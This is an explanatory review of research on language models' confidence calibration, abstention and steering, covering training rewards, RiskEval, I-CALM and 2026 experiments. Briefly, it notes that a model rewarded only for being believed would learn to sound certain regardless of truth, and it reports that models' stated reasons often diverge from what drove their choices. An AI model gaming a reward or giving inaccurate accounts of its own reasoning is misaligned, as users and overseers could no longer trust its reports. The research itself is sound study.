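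Errors can go unnoticed even after training that rewards honest confidence. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 on each of 100 questions, and that option is right on 90 of them. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the ten errors from the rest, it can do no better than to report 90% confidence on all 100. It is then perfectly calibrated and earns the highest reward available to it, but it is still 90% confident in ten wrong answers. More training on similar questions may reveal a pattern in the errors, such as that they concern popular myths, but that would help only with questions that fit the pattern.

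Damani and colleagues' results fit this account, since their model was much better calibrated on HotpotQA than elsewhere. But their model reasoned before stating its confidence, which might reveal mistakes that reading the question alone does not. Yax and colleagues did not test models that reason, or very large ones. Consistency is also a useful guide, because a model that has good knowledge of a subject will mostly be right when it strongly favours an answer. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, it was accuracy tracking that failed to transfer.

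### What supplies the target

Training methods differ in the target they use for a model's confidence. Most recent methods use whether the model's answer was correct. Damani and colleagues compared their reward with two others based on correctness, and all three reached about 62% accuracy on HotpotQA.

One method applied the Brier penalty only to the part of the output containing the analysis and the confidence, which removes the incentive to give nonsense answers. The resulting model had a calibration error of 0.08 but an AUROC of only 0.53, so it had mostly learned the right average level of confidence. The other method gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Several methods from 2025 use the same scheme with different values. Its calibration error was 0.31. That reward only trains a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above 50%, so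 the model has no incentive to distinguish 55% from 95%. The comparison is a little unfair to this method, because the testers forbade the model to abstain and asked for a confidence instead.

Of these targets, only outcomes directly concern the truth, but they require questions with known answers and a reliable way to check the model's responses. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers because errors in automatic checking could make training unstable. A faulty answer key also distorts what the model learns. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong and the model cannot tell which, the best confidence to state in an answer that is certainly correct is 90%.

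Semantic entropy probes and Yona and colleagues' "faithful uncertainty" both take agreement among a model's own samples as their target. Measuring this agreement requires no answer key, but it misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) drew three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions from two models. All three agreed with the original wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

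Those numbers are small, but the study also gives a reason not to assume that measuring agreement between samples works better than asking a model for its confidence. Without special training, the two models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. However, three samples give only a coarse measure of agreement, and the stated-confidence results are far better than Kumaran's, so they may not hold for harder questions.

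A third kind of training target is how a listener responds to the answer. In 2024, Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal proposed having one model answer and another play the listener. The answering model's reward depends on how confident the listener seems to be in the answer. This can train the model's use of ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "almost certainly" as well as percentages, because the listener's reaction shows how strong the phrase is.

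Listeners and scoring rules are closely related. Suppose a listener acts on an answer only if the model's stated confidence q is above her threshold t. Give the model 1 − t points if she acts on a right answer, −t if she acts on a wrong one and 0 if she doesn't act. These are the payoffs that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, multiplied by 1 − t. If listeners' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average payoff is

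for a right answer: ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = ½[1 − (1 − q)²]
for a wrong answer: −∫₀^q t dt = −½q²

This is exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward, so training a model with the Brier penalty is equivalent to training it for listeners with every possible threshold. If all the listeners had a threshold of 0.5, the model would get the same reward for saying 51% as for saying 99%, just as it would under the reward for abstaining.

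A simulated listener may not react as people do, since people disagree about what hedges mean and trust longer explanations more. The model's reward must also depend on whether its answer is right, because a model rewarded just for being believed would learn to sound certain about everything.

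## Whether models act on their confidence

A doctor who estimates that a patient has a 60% chance of pneumonia gains nothing from the estimate if she would prescribe the same treatment at 5% or 95%. A language model could likewise report well-calibrated percentages but still answer every question, even when its confidence is low. Rats and monkeys do act on their confidence, by waiting longer for a reward or gambling more readily when they are more likely to be right. Two papers from 2026 tested language models on similar choices and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

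### Abstaining without a stated threshold

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase experiment that used the same questions in each phase. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice by adding three wrong options to each, ranging from plausible to absurd. For a question about who won an engineering award in 2010, the options included the chemist Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

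In the baseline phase, models had to pick one of four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to the number of its chosen option, then rescaled it with a temperature fitted on another 1,000 questions. The raw probabilities were far too extreme, and the best temperature was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for a DeepSeek model. In a separate exchange, each model rated its confidence in its answer with one of ten labels. The researchers did not mention abstaining in this phase, so neither confidence measure could simply reflect a decision to abstain.

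In the free-abstention phase, models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, mostly those on which its answer-token confidence had been low. Kumaran and colleagues described its choices with the formula

Pr(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(T − C) / τ))

where C is the model's confidence, T is the confidence at which it abstains half the time, and τ describes how gradually it switches from one choice to the other. For GPT-4o, T was about 0.77 and τ about 0.20. It would therefore decline about 79% of the questions on which its confidence was 0.5, and 34% of those on which it was 0.9.

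The 77% threshold is uncertain. It comes from an equation that also includes question difficulty, whereas the supplement's coefficients for confidence alone put this halfway point at about 56%. Difficulty was a weak predictor, so adding it should not have moved the threshold this far.

A model might also decline questions for reasons unrelated to its confidence, such as their topic. Kumaran and colleagues therefore recorded how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and the type of question. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of these. It still left most of the variation in GPT-4o's choices unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

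The other models also abstained more when their confidence was low, but they differed greatly in how cautious they were:

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Declined | Right when it chose to answer | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |

(The fourth column follows from the counts of right and wrong answers. The supplement prints slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen.)

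Abstaining made the models only a little more accurate. GPT-4o used its confidence when deciding whether to abstain, but not nearly as well as it could have. Assuming it would have given the same answers in both phases, it declined 63% of the questions it had got wrong and 53% of those it had got right. Its answer-token confidence had an AUROC of about 0.75 on these questions. If a strict confidence cut-off had withheld the same number of answers, about 80% of the remaining answers might have been right, assuming that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width.

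The prompt also pushed the models towards abstaining. The researchers told them to be very careful because some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Even so, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. This was reasonable for a study of what predicts abstention, because the model abstained so rarely, but the finding therefore holds for four of the five models.

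### Changing a model's confidence

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other. In the steering phase, Kumaran and colleagues therefore altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, the only one of the four models they could alter this way.

They took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They subtracted the average activations for the low-confidence group from those for the high-confidence group to get a direction in the network. While Gemma worked on 500 new questions, they pushed its activations along this direction or the opposite one, by a small fraction of the activations' usual size.

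Steering greatly changed how often Gemma declined to answer. Without steering, it declined about 28% of the questions. It declined 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. As Gemma answered more questions, the share of its answers that were right fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as one would expect if it was attempting questions that it had good reason to avoid.

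Kumaran and colleagues then asked whether steering had changed Gemma's confidence or only its willingness to answer at a given level of confidence. They estimated that 67% of the effect came from the change in confidence and 26% from a change in the decision rule.

That 67% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured confidence here as the probability of the best real option minus the probability of the option to decline. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it declined exactly when this difference was negative. So finding that steering worked mostly by shifting the difference is close to finding that Gemma chose its most probable option.

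The direction itself has a similar problem, because the researchers used the same difference to sort questions into high and low confidence. Part of what they added to the network may therefore have been an inclination towards option 5. It can't have been only that, because Gemma's average confidence in its answer also differed widely between the two groups, at 0.64 and 0.29. A cleaner test would take the direction from the baseline phase, when there was no option to decline, and check whether adding it still changed how often Gemma declined. Kumaran's steering of stated confidence, in his separate study of commitment, supports the same conclusion.

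### Following an instructed threshold

In the last phase, the researchers told models which threshold to use. They instructed each model to privately estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that its answer was right, then give the answer if the estimate was above a threshold T and output "5" if it was below. They ran every question with thresholds from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, and at any given threshold they declined more often when their baseline confidence was low. For GPT-4o the two influences were about equally strong. But the models didn't follow the instruction exactly. A model that did would have a 50% chance of answering when its confidence equalled the threshold. For GPT-4o, the halfway threshold was instead about

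T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

with both numbers in percent. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was already declining half the time at a threshold of 46%. With an instructed threshold of 50%, it needed a confidence of about 82% before it was more likely to answer than not.

At the same 80% confidence, the halfway threshold was 53.5% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. The 76% would mean that DeepSeek follows the threshold almost perfectly, but only on the hardest possible question, because the figure omits the equation's difficulty term. On a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's coefficients give a halfway threshold of about 96%, which would mean it answers too readily.

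Raising the threshold by 10 points also made GPT-4o's remaining answers only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. A user who told it to answer only when more than 90% sure would have got fewer answers, and well under 90% of them would have been right.

Gemma needed a different prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and only about a third at higher thresholds. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a model that followed the instruction would have declined every question at a threshold of 100%, regardless of its confidence. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one with which Gemma did this. Thirteen of the paraphrases produced more than 80% abstention at that threshold, so high abstention did not depend on one unusual wording, although the researchers did choose the most favourable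 of the 20. Gemma's results with the original prompt show that a model can fail to use its confidence just because of the prompt's wording.

Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for answer-token confidence. It was much worse than answer-token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state. In Gemma, probes on the activations just before the answer could predict both measures, and the same activations contained further information about whether the model would later abstain. This extra information doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers are correct, because a probe trained to detect right answers did not improve predictions of abstention after controlling for both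 confidence measures.

### Ignoring the size of a penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used a test called RiskEval, which varies the penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, with λ as high as 100. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.99 when λ is 100. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, and gave the scoring rule but not the threshold, so the model had to work it out.

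The researchers tested ten models released in 2025, some of which reasoned before answering, on Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions and school arithmetic. As the penalty for wrong answers rose, the models' abstention rates and average stated confidence hardly changed. On the two-stage account, a higher penalty should leave confidence unchanged but raise the threshold for answering, so the models should have abstained more often.

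To compare penalties of different sizes, Wang and colleagues divide the average score by 1 + λ. A model that answers every question then scores its accuracy minus the correct threshold. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 20% right would score 0.20 − 0.99 = −0.79, while one that declines every question would score 0.

They also calculated what each model would have scored if software had applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more:

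| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own choices | Score with the rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.368 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 | 0.174 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 | 0.025 |

GPT-5-nano gains the most from the rule. With a penalty of 10, it should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. Its average stated confidence was 51%, yet it answered most of the questions. But its improved score is almost exactly what it would have earned by never answering. None of the ten models scored above zero under the rule. On this exam, a program that declined every question would have beaten all of them, including the versions that followed Wang and colleagues' "optimal" policy, which is optimal only if the stated confidence is accurate.

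Regret, in the last column, measures how far a model's choices fell short of the best ones by its own confidence estimates. When a choice breaks the rule, regret is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold. Otherwise it is zero. Qwen's regret is tiny because its stated confidence was near certainty for almost every answer. Given that confidence, answering was often the right choice, so its very poor score comes mainly from overconfidence. GPT-5-nano's regret is about fifteen times as large because it gave answers despite stating low confidence in them, which is the failure RiskEval was designed to catch.

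Wang and colleagues added a sentence telling models to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this barely changed how often they abstained. The rule does not always improve on a model's own choices. On school arithmetic, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 81% although nearly all its answers were right, and the rule slightly lowered its average score across all penalties.

### Paying a model to abstain

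In RiskEval, a model that declines to answer scores 0, so a prompt can encourage abstention only by raising the penalty for errors. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for abstaining. Its prompt includes a request for the model's confidence, the score for each outcome and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so the best confidence threshold for answering is 0.7.

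A model can make fewer errors by declining more questions, including ones it would have answered correctly. To detect this, Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after every abstention. They could then add the share of wrong answers the model withheld to the share of right answers it gave, and subtract 1. The result is 1 if the model withholds all its wrong answers and no right ones, and 0 if it declines at random. For GPT-4o in the free-abstention phase, the same calculation gives only about 0.63 + 0.47 − 1 = 0.10, again assuming that its answers stayed the same.

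The researchers tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, and removed one part of the prompt at a time:

| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| without asking for confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| without the principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

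Asking the model to state its confidence as a number made it much less cautious and better at choosing which questions to answer, which is some evidence that stating a confidence affects the decision. A reminder of the stakes could have the same effect on a person who was about to leave half a quiz blank.

The payoffs matter too, though not in the way the arithmetic requires. Zong and colleagues multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. A model that maximised its expected points would have changed its behaviour completely each time:

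| Right / wrong / abstain | Best threshold | Errors withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by a hundred had almost no effect, just as in RiskEval, but raising the reward for abstaining had a large one. Even then, GPT-5 mini answered 68% of the questions it could answer correctly, earning 1 point for each when saying "I don't know" would have earned 40. It seems to have treated the large reward as a hint that abstaining was welcome, without working out which choice would earn more points.

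Zong and colleagues also compared their prompt with software that withheld the answers with the lowest stated confidence, at the same overall rate. They report that the prompt improved targeting by 28.7% on average across three models, but results ranged from 78% better than the software for a small Llama model and 16% better for a Gemini model to 8% worse for GPT-5 mini. For the Llama model at least, the decision to answer seems to draw on something that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, which fits Kumaran and colleagues' account of a richer internal state.

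### Why the results differ

Kumaran and colleagues say that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer, while Wang and colleagues say that models' confidence is disconnected from that decision. Both can be right because they measured different things.

A model can use its confidence to choose which questions to decline without using the stakes to decide how many. Suppose a model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 questions. It should decline 50 of them when the penalty is 1 and 90 when the penalty is 9, but it always declines the 20 it is least sure of. In the free-abstention phase it would appear to act perfectly on its confidence, because it never declines a question it is surer of than one it answers. In RiskEval it would seem to ignore its confidence, because its abstention rate would not change with the penalty.

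This would explain much of the difference, but not why instructed thresholds changed how many questions models declined. A model can compare an instructed threshold directly with its confidence, but it first has to convert a penalty of 9 into a threshold of 90%. Most of these models could surely do that calculation if asked, but they may not do it unprompted when the question is about something else, such as bird anatomy.

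Another possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues measured the wrong kind of confidence. They acknowledge that a model's decisions might agree better with an internal probability than with the percentage it states. This could change the figures for regret, but it cannot easily explain why abstention stayed flat, because they counted abstentions directly. The internal probabilities would have to be so close to 1 that even a threshold of 0.99 made little difference. That is conceivable for models that reason first, since their reasoning usually settles the answer before they write it down, but it is harder to believe of all ten models.

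The wording and the tasks also differed. Kumaran and colleagues warned models to be careful and let them decline simply by typing "5". Wang and colleagues told them to act as expert test-takers and give their best answer, often to an open question. Such details can greatly affect how often a model answers. When Zong and colleagues told the small Llama model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions. The two studies also used mostly different models, and the four in the abstention study all answered without reasoning first. The Llama model that Kumaran and colleagues left out resembled the models in RiskEval.

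One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give the same models the same questions, in neutral wording, under three sets of instructions:

- Penalty only. A wrong answer loses 1 point, or 9.
- Threshold only. Answer if you are more than 50% sure, or 90%.
- Both. A wrong answer loses 9 points, so answer only if you are more than 90% sure.

The penalties and thresholds match, so a model that maximised its expected points would behave the same way under all three. The researchers would first measure answer-token confidence and stated confidence, without mentioning abstention. They would use both multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

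If models respond to thresholds but not to penalties, they have trouble converting a penalty into a threshold, and instructions that state both should solve the problem. Kalai and his colleagues recommend this format for benchmarks. If a model's choices follow its answer-token confidence but not its stated confidence under every instruction, then regret based on stated confidence is misleading. If both instructions work on multiple-choice questions and neither works on open ones, the failure is due to the task. I-CALM's payoff tests already slightly favour the first explanation, because GPT-5 mini did not respond to the penalty even in a prompt that got it to abstain often.

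### Asking for help

A person who is unsure of an answer can decline to give it, look again, or ask someone. Option 5 in the instructed-threshold phase resembled asking someone, because the prompt described it as a wish to seek the advice of an "oracle" model that knew all the right answers. Models chose this option more often the less confident they were.

Asking has a different threshold from abstaining, though. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L, and advice that is always right costs k points. A model that asks gets 1 − k, so it should ask whenever its credence p in its own answer satisfies

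p < 1 − k / (1 + L)

With L = 1 and k = 0.2, a model should ask whenever p is below 0.9, but without help it should decline to answer only when p is below 0.5. If asking carries no penalty, a model should ask whenever it has any doubt, to maximize accuracy. The prompt set no penalty for asking the oracle, which may be one reason GPT-4o chose option 5 so often when its confidence was well above the threshold. This can't be the main reason, because DeepSeek got the same prompt and was much less likely to ask.

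The experiments on human information seeking went further, because Desender and colleagues' participants received the second look they paid for and could use it, and nobody told them how unsure they had to be before paying. The models never received any advice, so we can't tell from their choices whether they would ask only when advice was worth the price, or whether they would use it well. Like people, the models differed enormously in how cautious they were. The five models that could abstain freely declined between 4% and 82% of the questions.

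### Whether a model's reasons match its choices

Asking a model why it declined is more direct but may not settle the question, because the model can give a sensible reason that had little influence on what it did. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how often this happens, using choices unrelated to abstention.

Freedman and Toni asked four models, each with and without reasoning, to choose between two options described by four attributes. For example, two drugs might be low, medium or high in efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence, with each drug better than the other on at least one of these. The model had to pick one and name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight the model gave to each attribute from its choices on 400 problems, then predicted its choices on 100 new problems.

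Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1.2. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal. Efficacy adds 1.5 in favour of A and safety adds 2.4 in favour of B, so the model should choose B because of its safety.

Across drugs, public policies and software, these weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute that a model named matched the one identified by the weights in only 61.0% of cases. Usually only two or three of the four attributes favour the chosen option, which makes a match by chance more likely. If two do, naming one of them at random would match half the time.

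Some of the mismatches are harmless, because it makes little difference which attribute a model names when two matter almost equally. Freedman and Toni found that models disagreed with the weights in 42% of the closest cases but in only 11% of the clearest ones. The models also didn't name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, models almost never named symmetry as the deciding attribute.

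When the weights inferred from the model's past choices and the model's own explanation disagreed about which attribute mattered, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the problem and asked again. Across 314 such cases, removing the attribute that the weights identified changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the attribute that the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. The named attribute had some influence, but past choices were a better guide to what mattered than the model's explanation.

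These were artificial problems with two options, and Freedman and Toni claim only that the models have a weak kind of belief that consists of a stable pattern of choices. Their results are still a reason to be cautious when a model says "I declined because I wasn't sure". It may have declined because it was unsure or because it was prompted to be careful. Repeating the question without that instruction would be a better test than asking for an explanation.
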